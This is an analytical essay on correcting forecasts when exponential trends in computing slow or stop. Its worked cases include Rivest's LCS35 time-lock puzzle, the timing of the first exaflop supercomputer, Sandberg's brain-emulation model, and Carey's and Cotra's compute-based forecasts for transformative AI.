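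Better data might not help. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Up to that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements couldn't distinguish a ceiling at twice the current level from one a million times higher. If we assume a logistic curve instead, three perfect measurements determine all of its parameters, but that precision comes from the choice of curve rather than the data.

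They also tried to recover a known ceiling of 1 from five slightly noisy points, all taken before the curve's midpoint. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when they had to estimate the growth rate too, and 1.04 when they already knew it. They present this as evidence that knowing more about the process helps. The test was generous because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. The individual estimates were also more scattered when they knew the growth rate, with a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.14, so a single forecast would not clearly have been more accurate.

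These fits tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, whatever the year. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production kept rising. A logistic curve fitted to transistor counts in any decade would tend to show Moore's law about to end, much like the warnings that failed. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow abruptly. Independent evidence about the ceiling, such as a physical limit, is more useful than a better fit.

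A partial breakdown is easier to detect after it happens than to predict. If the cost of transistors began falling at half its old rate, the gap between the old forecast and the actual cost would exceed two standard deviations of Farmer and Lafond's shocks after about four years. If good and bad years came in runs, as Farmer and Lafond found, it would take about seven years. Anyone forecasting before the break would have to guess its date and the new doubling time.

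### The LCS35 puzzle

Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, made such a guess in 1999. The university's Laboratory for Computer Science was sealing a time capsule for its 35th anniversary, and Rivest set an accompanying puzzle, LCS35, which he intended to take 35 years to solve. The Register (2019) reports that he promised to reveal the capsule's contents in about 2033, or earlier if someone solved the puzzle.

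The solver squares 2, divides the result by a fixed 2,048-bit number and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on each new remainder, for about 80 trillion squarings in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Finishing sooner requires a faster machine or a faster method of squaring. Rivest could check an answer quickly because he knew the two prime numbers whose product is the divisor, which let him skip most of the squarings.

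Rivest needed a forecast of computer speed to choose the number of squarings. The code he published, *Program to create "Time-Lock Puzzle" for LCS35 Time Capsule* (Rivest, 1999), assumed that a computer of 1999 could do 3,000 squarings a second. It also assumed that speed would grow by 22.04 percent a year through 2012, making computers about 13 times faster, and then by 7.5 percent a year, making them roughly five times faster again. This is a partial breakdown with a break year of 2012, in which the doubling time rises from 3.5 years to 9.6. Rivest later explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that the figures came from the semiconductor industry's roadmaps. The program assumed that the solver would upgrade to a faster computer every year, and added up the squarings from 1999 to 2033.

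The formula for T′ does not apply directly because the puzzle requires a total amount of work, not a particular speed. Without the slowdown, the same number of squarings would have taken until about 2025, so the slowdown added nearly nine years. If a full breakdown had stopped speed from growing beyond the level forecast for 2013, the solver would still have finished, in about 2060.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 puzzle on April 15, 2019. This took him three years and three months, according to Rivest's slides for the ceremony, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). Fabrot used an ordinary Intel desktop processor, and ScienceAlert quotes him as saying that each billion squarings took about 22 minutes. A second team, Cryptophage, finished on May 10 after two months, using a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk and a chip that engineers can rewire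 for a particular task.

| | Squarings per second |
|---|---|
| Rivest's assumption for 1999 | 3,000 |
| Rivest's forecast for 2012 | 40,000 |
| Rivest's forecast for 2017 | 65,000 |
| Rivest's forecast for 2033 | 207,000 |
| Fabrot, 2016–2019 | about 760,000 |
| Cryptophage, 2019 | about 15 million |

Rivest said at the ceremony that "we were within a factor of two", since the puzzle had lasted 20 years instead of 35. This understates the forecast's error, because Fabrot didn't start until about 2016. His computer was about 12 times faster than Rivest had expected for those years, and more than three times faster than he had expected for 2033. Cryptophage's computer was about 200 times faster than the forecast for 2019.

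In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest attributed the error in his forecast to "hardware and software advances beyond what I predicted". Most of Fabrot's advantage seems to have come from software. Flamm's growth rates for Intel processors running one task at a time imply a 32-fold gain between 1999 and 2016, while Rivest had assumed a 20-fold gain. Hardware therefore beat the forecast by a factor of only about 1.6. The remaining factor of about 8 would have come from better software and any processor features that speed up multiplying long numbers but hardly affect general tests. Rivest had measured the starting speed with a Java program, while Fabrot used GMP, a library optimised for arithmetic on very large numbers.

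An informal test supports the same conclusion. In 2019 the security company Sophos ran the squaring loop on a Mac in plain Python, a slow programming language, and got about 62,500 squarings a second, compared with Rivest's forecast of 75,000 for that year. The close match is partly luck, because Python in 2019 differs from Java in 1999, but it suggests that Rivest forecast the speed of unoptimised code rather well.

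Rivest's hardware forecast for LCS35 did well, even though he expected the slowdown to come after 2012. Flamm's figures show growth in single-task speed falling sharply after 2004, but from a much higher rate than Rivest had assumed, so the two errors largely cancelled out. His main mistake was to assume that the number of squarings per second depended only on the computer, when it also depended on the program.

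In 2019, Rivest set a replacement puzzle that requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as the original. In *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, MIT CSAIL expects it to last until at least 2034, although Rivest said at the ceremony that he had aimed for 50 years.

### The first exaflop computer

Supercomputers provide a cleaner test because the target is a speed and the benchmark has stayed the same. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest publicly known supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. The fastest machine passed one teraflop (10^12 FLOP per second) in 1997 and one petaflop (10^15) eleven years later, in 2008. At that pace, the first exaflop machine (10^18) would have arrived in 2019.

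Feldman (2017) showed in *TOP500 Meanderings* that the combined speed of the 500 machines had already been growing more slowly since about 2013 than it had before, and more slowly than Moore's law. One cause was the machines' growing demand for electricity. The machine that used the most power drew about 2 megawatts in 2007 and almost 18 in 2017, and a laboratory that reaches the limit of its power supply has to build a new facility or wait for more efficient chips. Buyers were also keeping their computers longer, so the average machine stayed on the list three times as long as in 2008.

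A chart in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) gives the change in numbers. A thousandfold increase used to take 11 years. Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, would take 15, and the recent average implied 20. The doubling time had therefore risen from 1.1 years to 2.0, which makes this a partial breakdown with a break year of 2013. The formula moves the exaflop date from mid-2019 to mid-2024:

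2013.5 + (20/11) × (2019.5 − 2013.5) = 2024.4

The first exaflop machine on the list was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, in mid-2022. The date from the old trend was three years too early, and the corrected date was two years too late. China had kept its newest machines off the list, so an unlisted one may have been first, in which case the corrected date was off by slightly more. The error probably arose mainly because the rates describe all 500 machines, while the forecast concerns only the fastest. Strohmaier noted that performance was becoming concentrated at the top of the list, and a government that wants to be first can pay for a bigger machine even if the average buyer cannot.

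People who followed the exascale projects themselves also had trouble predicting the date. *A Tightening Exascale Race Reveals Underlying Forces Shaping Supercomputing* (Feldman, 2018) relayed a report that China's machine could be up to a year late. Two months later, *Hyperion Provides Update to Exascale Efforts in US, China, Japan, and Europe* (Feldman, 2018) reported that analysts thought some schedules were slipping because countries wanted to use their own processors and support new kinds of work. In October 2021, Oak Ridge was already installing Frontier and still expected to deploy it that year, according to a news report copied in Future Timeline's *Supercomputing News and Discussions*.

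Forecasts of energy efficiency were too pessimistic. At the end of 2019, the IEEE Computer Society considered what it would take to improve on Summit, then the fastest machine, while staying near a recommended limit of 20 megawatts. It thought it unrealistic that five times the efficiency and seven times the speed would be enough, and preferred a factor of ten for both. Frontier later reached an exaflop on about 21 megawatts, with roughly seven times Summit's speed and less than four times its efficiency.

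The combined speed of the list has stayed close to the new trend. Starting from 1.21 exaflops in June 2018, growth of a thousandfold in 20 years gives about 22 exaflops for November 2026. The actual total was 19.57, according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report on the latest list. Doubling every 18 months, as in Moore's law, would have given 58 exaflops, and the old rate about 235.

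| | June 1993 | June 2018 | November 2026 | Doubling time, 1993–2018 | Doubling time, 2018–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 machines | 1.17 teraflops | 1.21 exaflops | 19.57 exaflops | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Fastest machine | 59.7 gigaflops | 122 petaflops | 2.198 exaflops | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 500th machine | 0.42 gigaflops | 0.72 petaflops | 2.86 petaflops | 1.2 years | 4.2 years |

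The fastest supercomputer in 2026 is LineShine, in Shenzhen. TOP500 (2026) counted it as the fifth exascale system when it entered the list in June. It kept first place in November with the same score (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

In the six months to November 2026, the TOP500 total grew by only 4.4 percent, a doubling time of eight years, and just 27 machines were new, the fewest ever. But 翁 reports that much of the newest hardware now goes into AI data centres, which mostly stay off the list, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI computing added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. An S-curve fitted to the TOP500 total would therefore show a ceiling in the market for scientific supercomputers, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a ceiling in computing.

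### A forecast with a ceiling: brain emulation

Anders Sandberg built the possibility of a ceiling into a forecast from the start. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), he estimated when whole brain emulation might become possible. This would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for everything uncertain, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to get a distribution. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs worked as follows:

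1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs, from networks of neurons down to individual molecules. The centre of the distribution is a detailed simulation of the brain's electrical activity. The level of detail determines the requirement, R.
2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Take a set of historical data on computing per dollar and draw the same number of points from it at random. Some points come up more than once and others not at all.
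4. Fit an S-curve to the resampled points. The curve describes the logarithm of computing per dollar, so growth can speed up before it slows.
5. Multiply the curve by the budget and find the year in which the result reaches R. If the curve levels off too low, there is no such year.
6. Draw a starting date for serious research within the next 30 years, then the time needed to develop a scanner (about 10 years, give or take 10) and to learn how to turn a scan into a working model (with a spread of 30 years).
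7. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Resampling shows how much the forecast depends on which data points happened to be available. If small changes in the data produce very different curves, the data do not determine the curve well.

Sandberg used two datasets, one published by Koh and Magee in 2006 and an older one that William Nordhaus published in 2001.

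| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that never get enough hardware | 20% | 51% |
| Median date in the other runs | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of dates in the other runs | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Chance of arrival before 2040 in the other runs | 2.4% | 10% |

Across all runs, the chance of an emulation by 2074 is only about 37 percent with the Nordhaus data, while with the other dataset it passes 50 percent at around that date. The median date among successful runs is five years earlier with the Nordhaus data, but more than half of all the Nordhaus runs never succeed, so they have no overall median. A low ceiling can make the median among successful runs earlier, because it removes runs with demanding requirements, which tend to have late dates.

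The fitted ceilings vary enormously. With the Koh and Magee data, the 90 percent range for computing per dollar in 2100, when nearly all the curves have levelled off, runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS. The top of this 37-order-of-magnitude range is physically absurd, because a dollar would buy more than 50 times as many operations per second as Lloyd's bound allows for a kilogram of matter. The fitted curves have a ceiling by assumption, but the fits give almost no information about where it is, a problem that Sandberg and colleagues described seven years later. The figure of 20 percent therefore depends mostly on the method, and Sandberg warned against treating it as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible.

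On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objected that an earlier version of the paper, which used the Nordhaus data, had the cost of computing fall to a permanent floor by about 2040. In the runs that failed, growing human bodies would forever remain a cheaper way to produce minds than building computers, which Hanson called "crazy implausible". He could accept physical limits and a slower fall in costs, but not that costs would soon stop falling while still far above those of biological brains, which are probably far from optimal themselves. He also pointed out that a budget that never grows implies an end to economic growth.

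The point about budgets is hard to dispute. If computing per dollar stopped improving but the budget grew by 3 percent a year, the project's computing power would double every 23 years and close a thousandfold gap in about 230 years. Hanson's comparison with biology is less convincing. A brain shows how few resources matter needs to produce a mind, but an emulation has to calculate what the brain's parts do, and if it has to track individual proteins, that could take vastly more resources than the brain uses. Energy use also supports some kind of floor on the cost of computing. When Sandberg fitted S-curves to energy efficiency, many of them approached or passed the Landauer limit after 2050, and some emulations needed more electricity than the world was producing. He left these energy costs out of his predicted dates.

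In an appendix to the later version, Sandberg conceded that a minimum cost per operation is "not obviously true", because a sufficiently rich civilization might be able to afford vast resources. He kept the S-curve for the main result but also ran the model with a plain exponential, which has no ceiling. Every run then eventually gets enough hardware, but the median date is 2115, with half the dates between 2101 and 2129.

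Removing the ceiling moved the median about 50 years later. A single exponential had to fit the whole historical record, including decades of slower growth, while the S-curves could follow the faster growth in the most recent data and extend it for a while before levelling off. The rate of growth before the ceiling therefore affected the date much more than the ceiling did, at least in the runs that succeeded. Assuming the faster rate was risky, because growth in computing per dollar seems to have slowed just before Koh and Magee published their data.

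An exponential with a break could also have fit the recent speed-up, but Sandberg was wary of using one. A forecaster can always put the break near or after the end of the data and get almost any rate of future progress, with no evidence to rule it out.

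## Reworking a forecast for a breakdown after 2017

Estimating when the money will run out is a less arbitrary way to place a break. Carey (2018) did this for the growing size of AI experiments in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, and forecast a break a few years after 2017.

### Carey's forecast

The forecast starts in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Training it took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 FLOP per second. OpenAI had found that the largest AI experiments were doubling in size every 3.5 months. Carey expected this to last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, after which experiments would grow only as fast as computing got cheaper. This would be a partial breakdown, with a break year between 2021 and 2027.

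If the computing used in experiments doubles every 3.5 months, it grows about tenfold a year. Computing per dollar was growing tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so nearly all the growth had to come from bigger budgets. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, and that a large technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly its whole annual research budget. The US government might be able to spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, a share it once spent on the Manhattan Project. The ten-year figure also assumes special hardware that makes computing a thousand times cheaper.

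Carey's footnotes contain a small error in calculating how fast spending grows. Spending grows at the rate of computation minus the rate of computing per dollar. Growth rates can be added and subtracted in this way, unlike doubling times. Computation was growing by 1.03 factors of ten a year and computing per dollar by 0.08 to 0.25, so spending was growing by 0.78 to 0.95, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey instead subtracted the yearly rate of cost decline from the number of years computation takes to grow tenfold, and got 1.13 to 1.39 years. The correct subtraction changes the result only slightly, with a technology company reaching its limit after 3.5 to 4.2 years instead of 3.7 to 4.6.

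Carey compared the trend with several guesses at how much computation human-level AI would require. One was the amount needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years of childhood, which is about 7 million petaflop/s-days at the median published estimate of 10^18 FLOP per second for a brain. Another was 300 years of the same simulation, because a person would need about that long to play the 2.5 million games that AlphaGo Zero played before it surpassed human players. The table applies the formula for a partial breakdown, with the break in 2021 or 2022, when a technology company's budget would run out.

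| Requirement | Doublings needed from October 2017 | Date on the old trend | Date after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years of a brain, median estimate | 11.8 | 2021 | 2021 |
| 300 years of a brain, median estimate | 15.8 | 2022 | 2024–2035 |
| 18 years of a brain, including its metabolism | 35.0 | 2028 | 2047–2105 |
| Evolution of nervous systems, lowest estimate | 60.8 | 2036 | 2078–2198 |

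These dates agree with Carey's conclusions that the trend would reach the median 18-year requirement within 3.5 years and that the last two rows were decades away. After the break, each year that remained on the old trend takes 4 to 12 years. If costs fall slowly, the forecast date for the 18-year simulation is only about two weeks before the break. If the brain needed twice as much computing, that date would be about three years later instead of 3.5 months later.

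*On AI and Compute*, a response from March 2019, puts the step from the 18-year requirement to the 300-year one at 14 more months on the trend, or "a few decades" of falling prices if the trend ended first. Those 14 months cover four doublings, which should take 16 years at the post's assumed rate of costs halving every four years.

The 3.5-month doubling didn't last, even though companies hadn't run out of money. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, compared with the six- to ninefold implied by Carey's trend. The two trends cover different sets of models, so the comparison is rough. Carey had called the 3.5 to 10 years an upper bound and warned that the trend might end sooner. Greg Brockman of OpenAI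 had told a congressional committee in 2018 that it would continue for another five years.

### Ten doublings to go in 2017

A simpler case shows how each kind of breakdown changes a predicted date. Suppose that in 2017 a technology needs computing per dollar to double ten more times, a factor of 1,024, and that no other advance would bring it sooner. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the technology arrives in 2037.

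If the trend breaks in 2017 and each doubling then takes three years instead of two, the predicted date moves from 2037 to 2017 + (3/2) × 20 = 2047. If each doubling takes four years, the pace for transistor density that Merritt reported in June 2017, the date is 2057. After a full breakdown, the predicted milestone is never reached on a fixed budget, but is reached in about 2250 if the budget grows by 3 percent a year.

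The predicted date depends less on the year of the break than on the new doubling time. If the old pace continues until 2022 and the doubling time then rises to four years, the predicted date is 2052, five years earlier than if the same slowdown had begun in 2017.

In forecasts made long before 2017, many of the predicted doublings were due before that year. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, with an upper estimate of 10^17 for the brain. The gap is 16 doublings. Bostrom predicted that hardware would reach the brain estimate in about 2015 if speed doubled every 12 months and 2024 if it doubled every 18 months. The date formula gives 2014 and 2022.

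A break in 2017 has no effect on the 12-month version, since the hardware would already exist. In the 18-month version, supercomputers are still 3.3 doublings short of the requirement in 2017. If each doubling then took four years, they would reach it in 2030. If scaling broke down completely, they would stay at a tenth of it. The fastest real machine had passed 10^17 FLOP per second by June 2018, between the two forecasts. Bostrom would not have relied on the later date anyway, because he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, which for him meant after 2012. He thought later predictions should rest on studies of what was physically feasible.

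### Adding the drivers together

The illustration changes a great deal if hardware is one driver of several. Effective compute is the product of computing per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency. When quantities multiply, their doublings add. If N doublings are needed from year t0, and the three drivers supply h, s and a doublings a year, the date is

T = t0 + N/(h + s + a)

Suppose hardware adds 0.5 doublings a year, as before, spending adds 0.25, and better algorithms add 0.5. Together they add 1.25 doublings a year, so the ten doublings take eight years.

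| Hardware after 2017 | Date with hardware only | Doublings a year from all three drivers | Date with all three drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | 2037 | 1.25 | 2025 |
| Doubles every 4 years | 2057 | 1.00 | 2027 |
| Stops improving | Never | 0.75 | 2030 |

A full breakdown delays the predicted date by about five years if spending and algorithms also drive progress, but if hardware is the only driver, the predicted milestone is never reached because nothing else can supply the remaining doublings. With all three drivers working, hardware would have supplied four of the ten doublings by 2025. After hardware stops improving, spending and algorithms have to supply those four as well, at a combined 0.75 a year, which takes another 5.3 years.

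The delay is short partly because the target is close. Losing hardware as a driver makes any wait two thirds longer. If the technology needed 25 doublings instead of ten, it would arrive in 2037 with all three drivers, or in 2050 if hardware scaling broke down completely.

Spending can also stop growing, as it does in Carey's forecast. If hardware stops improving in 2017 and the budget stops growing in 2025, at four times its original size, six doublings will have happened by 2025. Algorithms then need another eight years to supply the remaining four doublings, which moves the predicted date to 2033.

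All of this assumes that a hardware slowdown wouldn't change the pace of spending or algorithmic progress, but it might. A company might buy more chips to make up for slower ones, or invest less because each dollar brings less improvement. Algorithmic progress could also slow, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties AI progress directly to the growth of computation, and in its illustrative scenario a slowdown delays one milestone from 2029 to 2033.

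Some forecasters extrapolate from AI's past progress without considering hardware. Their forecasts still depend on growth in computing and spending, because past progress reflects that growth. *On AI and Compute* summarises an argument by Ben Garfinkel, who took OpenAI's finding as bad news. He argued that if progress from 2012 to 2017 had required 300,000 times as much computation, AI algorithms were less effective than people had thought, and progress would slow when spending did. The post disagrees, because nobody could measure the systems' capabilities very precisely and researchers might have underrated them instead. But a commenter pointed out that anyone who had extrapolated from recent results without knowing about the growth in computation should now expect human-level AI later. This seems right whether or not Garfinkel was correct about algorithms, provided the growth in computation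 does slow.

Adding rates works only when one driver can make up for another. In Sandberg's model of brain emulation, for example, extra neuroscience can't replace missing hardware. Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of the successful runs with one dataset and 32 percent with the other. In the remaining runs, a small delay in hardware would not have changed the date.

### Combining scenarios by probability

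In 2017 nobody knew whether or how transistor scaling would break down. A forecaster could reasonably have given a 40 percent chance to hardware staying on trend, 45 percent to a doubling time of four years and 15 percent to a full breakdown. If hardware is the only driver, the chance that the technology has arrived is 40 percent from 2037, rises to 85 percent in 2057 and stays there.

The median date is 2057, the first year by which the technology has at least a 50 percent chance of having arrived. There is no mean date, because in one scenario the technology never arrives. The forecaster can still report the mean for the cases in which it does, about 2048, but only together with the 15 percent chance that it doesn't.

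It's tempting to average the growth rates and calculate one date from the result:

0.40 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.3125 doublings a year

At that rate ten doublings take 32 years, which gives 2049. This date is misleading because none of the scenarios leads to it, and the chance of arrival by 2049 is still 40 percent, the same as by 2037. Averaging the rates goes wrong because the waiting time is the number of doublings divided by the rate. A full breakdown has a rate of zero, which makes the wait infinite but only lowers the average rate.

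Averaging the amount of computing across scenarios is worse. The expected computing per dollar reaches the requirement in about 2040, when there is still a 60 percent chance that the actual figure is far below the requirement. The scenario in which hardware stays on trend contributes nearly all of that average, because computing per dollar grows much faster in that scenario.

The median can be too sensitive to the forecaster's probabilities. Raising the chance of staying on trend from 40 to 51 percent would move it from 2057 to 2037. In a real forecast, uncertainty about the requirement and the exact doubling time would smooth out this jump, but giving the whole distribution is still safer than giving one date from it.

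When the forecast includes all three drivers, the same beliefs about hardware affect the predicted date much less. The scenarios give 2025, 2027 and 2030, so the median is 2027 and the mean, which now exists, is late 2026. Even averaging the growth rates gives 2026. So a forecaster who is unsure how likely a full breakdown is should first work out how much of the growth depends on hardware.

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes how a program called The Uncertain Future combined a user's distribution for the end of Moore's law with others, such as the computing needed to model a brain and the risk of a nuclear war. For many users, the future they considered most likely had less than half of the total probability. The 40 percent in this example is also less than half, even though 2037 would be the headline date of most forecasts. The program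 used a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of one can depend on the values of others. A forecaster could use one to make spending or algorithms depend on hardware instead of assuming that they don't.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) combines survey respondents' forecasts in a similar way. It averages their probabilities for each year, then finds the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, that year was 2047 in the 2023 survey, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Averaging probabilities instead of dates meant that people who thought the technology might never arrive could still be counted.

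Evidence since 2017 would have changed the forecaster's weights, in a direction that depends on which quantity has to double ten times. At the measured doubling times, logic density would complete ten doublings between 2059 and 2071, while computing per dollar on AI chips would complete them in 2034, three years earlier than the original forecast. If the ten doublings had to come from cheaper transistors, they might never happen.

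### Two forecasts made in 2017

In September 2017 Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research who also wrote the blog Radio Free Mobile, argued that the end of Moore's law pushed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable future. AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence* reprints the argument. Windsor's base date is 2040, when computers would overtake human intelligence if the exponential growth of the past 40 years continued for another 23. But he argued that beyond about 5 nm, chipmakers could no longer double the number of transistors in the same area every 18 months. Alternatives to silicon transistors were too early in development to replace them, so improvement would "slow to a crawl".

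Windsor gave no corrected date, but the formula gives one. Chipmakers reached the "5 nm" node in 2020, which leaves 20 years, or 13.3 doublings, before the base date. If computer capability depends on transistor density, the measured doubling times put the date between 2076 and 2092. If it depends on computing per dollar on AI chips, the date is 2043. Windsor was broadly right about density, and the conclusion would follow if density were the only source of progress.

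Windsor also thought that AI researchers were decades from coming close to solving three problems: training AI on much less data, getting it to apply what it learns in one task to another, and getting it to build its own models. The second prediction failed within a few years, when companies began training large language models once and using them for thousands of tasks. AI systems still need far more data than people do.

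Peter McCluskey published a more detailed forecast that December on the blog Bayesian Investor. It goes through four steps:

1. The middle estimates of the computing power of a brain run from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP per second. In 2015 that much computing would have cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour.
2. Organisations would probably start paying for human-level AI when it cost between $100,000 and $1 million an hour.
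3. In the worst case, the price therefore has to fall by a factor of 10,000. At 12 years for each tenfold fall, this takes 48 years and gives 2063 as a rough upper bound.
4. Developers then need perhaps 10 to 30 years of trial and error, because raising an AI to the level of a five-year-old child might take one to three years of brain-equivalent computing, and they might have to try it tens to thousands of times.

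McCluskey concluded that the chance of human-level AI arriving in a given year would peak in the mid to late 2030s.

A break in the hardware trend would affect the upper bound of this forecast much more than the middle. If the brain performs 10^19 FLOP per second, near the middle of the range, that much computing was already affordable in 2017, so slower hardware progress would only make the trial and error more expensive. The upper bound is 2063 if prices fall tenfold every twelve years, but 2031 if they fall tenfold every four. One commenter suggested that progress might go half as fast once chips reached the limits on energy use, which McCluskey expected in about 2022. Halving the slower rate from then on would move the upper bound from 2063 to 2104.

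| Assumption in 2017 | Forecaster | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Density stops doubling every 18 months beyond about 5 nm | Windsor | Held |
| Slower density growth brings computer progress to a crawl | Windsor | Failed for AI chips |
| Density hits the Landauer limit in 2021 or 2022 | McCluskey | Failed: density is still rising, and chips remain far above the limit |
| Computing costs fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, probably nearer 12 | McCluskey | Range held for AI chips, but the fall takes under 6 years |
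| Energy efficiency improves more slowly in the 2020s | McCluskey | No clear slowdown on AI chips |
| Sales of AI hardware grow by about 15 percent a year | McCluskey | Failed: growth was much faster |

McCluskey did better by choosing computing per dollar and not assuming that a physical limit on density would also stop costs from falling. He relied on experience curves, as in Wright's law, so he had to forecast sales. Nvidia's recent figures suggested growth of 15 to 100 percent a year. McCluskey chose 15 percent, the rate at which processor shipments grew between 1995 and 2010, and attributed much of the recent growth to fads. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of chips sold grew 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that by the growth in performance per dollar gives growth in chip spending of about 68 percent a year.

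Under Wright's law, the extra production should have made costs fall faster than McCluskey expected, and they did. This only weakly supports the law, because much of the improvement came from tensor cores and narrower number formats, which designers might have introduced without the extra production.

McCluskey and Carey both took their range for costs from AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which reported that the cheapest hardware was getting ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years, compared with every 4 years over the previous quarter of a century. Their agreement is therefore no extra evidence for the range. The data were also for general hardware. In the comments on *On AI and Compute*, its author admitted missing this in Carey's figures, and expected the cost of computing on specialised AI chips to fall faster for a while.

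The slow rate remained a common assumption for years. In 2022, *AI and Compute*, from the Washington research centre CSET, still assumed that computing per dollar would double every four years, with two years as the optimistic end of its range. For AI chips, it has doubled every 1.7 years.

Neither Windsor nor McCluskey allowed for companies rapidly increasing their spending on training a single system. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the most computation-heavy training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, spending added 1.26 doublings of training computation a year, while improvements in computing per dollar on AI chips added 0.59. A full breakdown in hardware progress would therefore have slowed the growth of training computation by only about a third, if companies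 had kept increasing their budgets at the same rate.

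## Forecasts in which spending and algorithms also grow

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, accounts for progress in hardware, spending and algorithms. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and the report became one of the most influential attempts to predict when advanced AI will arrive from trends in computing. Early critics said that its dates depended on Moore's law. That was a fair criticism of dates late in the century, but the biggest error so far has been in the forecast for algorithms.

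### Cotra's requirements and trends

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model capable of that. Epoch AI divides the calculation into how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms and how much computation a developer could pay for in each later year.

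Nobody knows the first number, so Cotra used six estimates based on the brain, the genome and evolution, and gave each a weight.

| Estimate | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
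| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much data a network must process before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse, measured by the time a person would need to process the same data. A network learning to complete sentences gets this feedback within seconds, while one learning to run a company might wait years. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

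The evolution estimate assumes about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. For the lifetime estimate, Cotra started from about 10^27 FLOP and raised it, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and because such a low requirement would have meant that existing AI projects already had a good chance of producing TAI. The last 10 percent of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

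Three trends determine what a developer can afford after 2025:

1. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years until it is a million times lower. That takes 20 halvings, so prices level off in about 2075.
2. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. After that it grows with the economy, at about 3 percent a year.
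3. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between the six estimates.

Including the third trend partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that the requirement falls as researchers learn more, although Cotra had to guess how fast it falls. Together, the trends add between 1.2 and 1.4 doublings of effective compute a year while spending is still rising.

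Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected the reasoning behind these numbers. Prices had recently been halving only about every 3.5 years, but Cotra gave some weight to the faster earlier trend. She also expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time sixfold gain, with a factor of three from moving data less and a factor of two from 8-bit arithmetic. She thought an AI company could spend $100 billion on a training run by 2040, and based the spending limit of 1 percent of GDP on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Of all the report's estimates, she considered the price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken".

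The chance that TAI is affordable in a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the effective compute a developer can buy that year. The distribution covers about 20 orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase in affordable compute adds only a few percentage points. The estimated chance was about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

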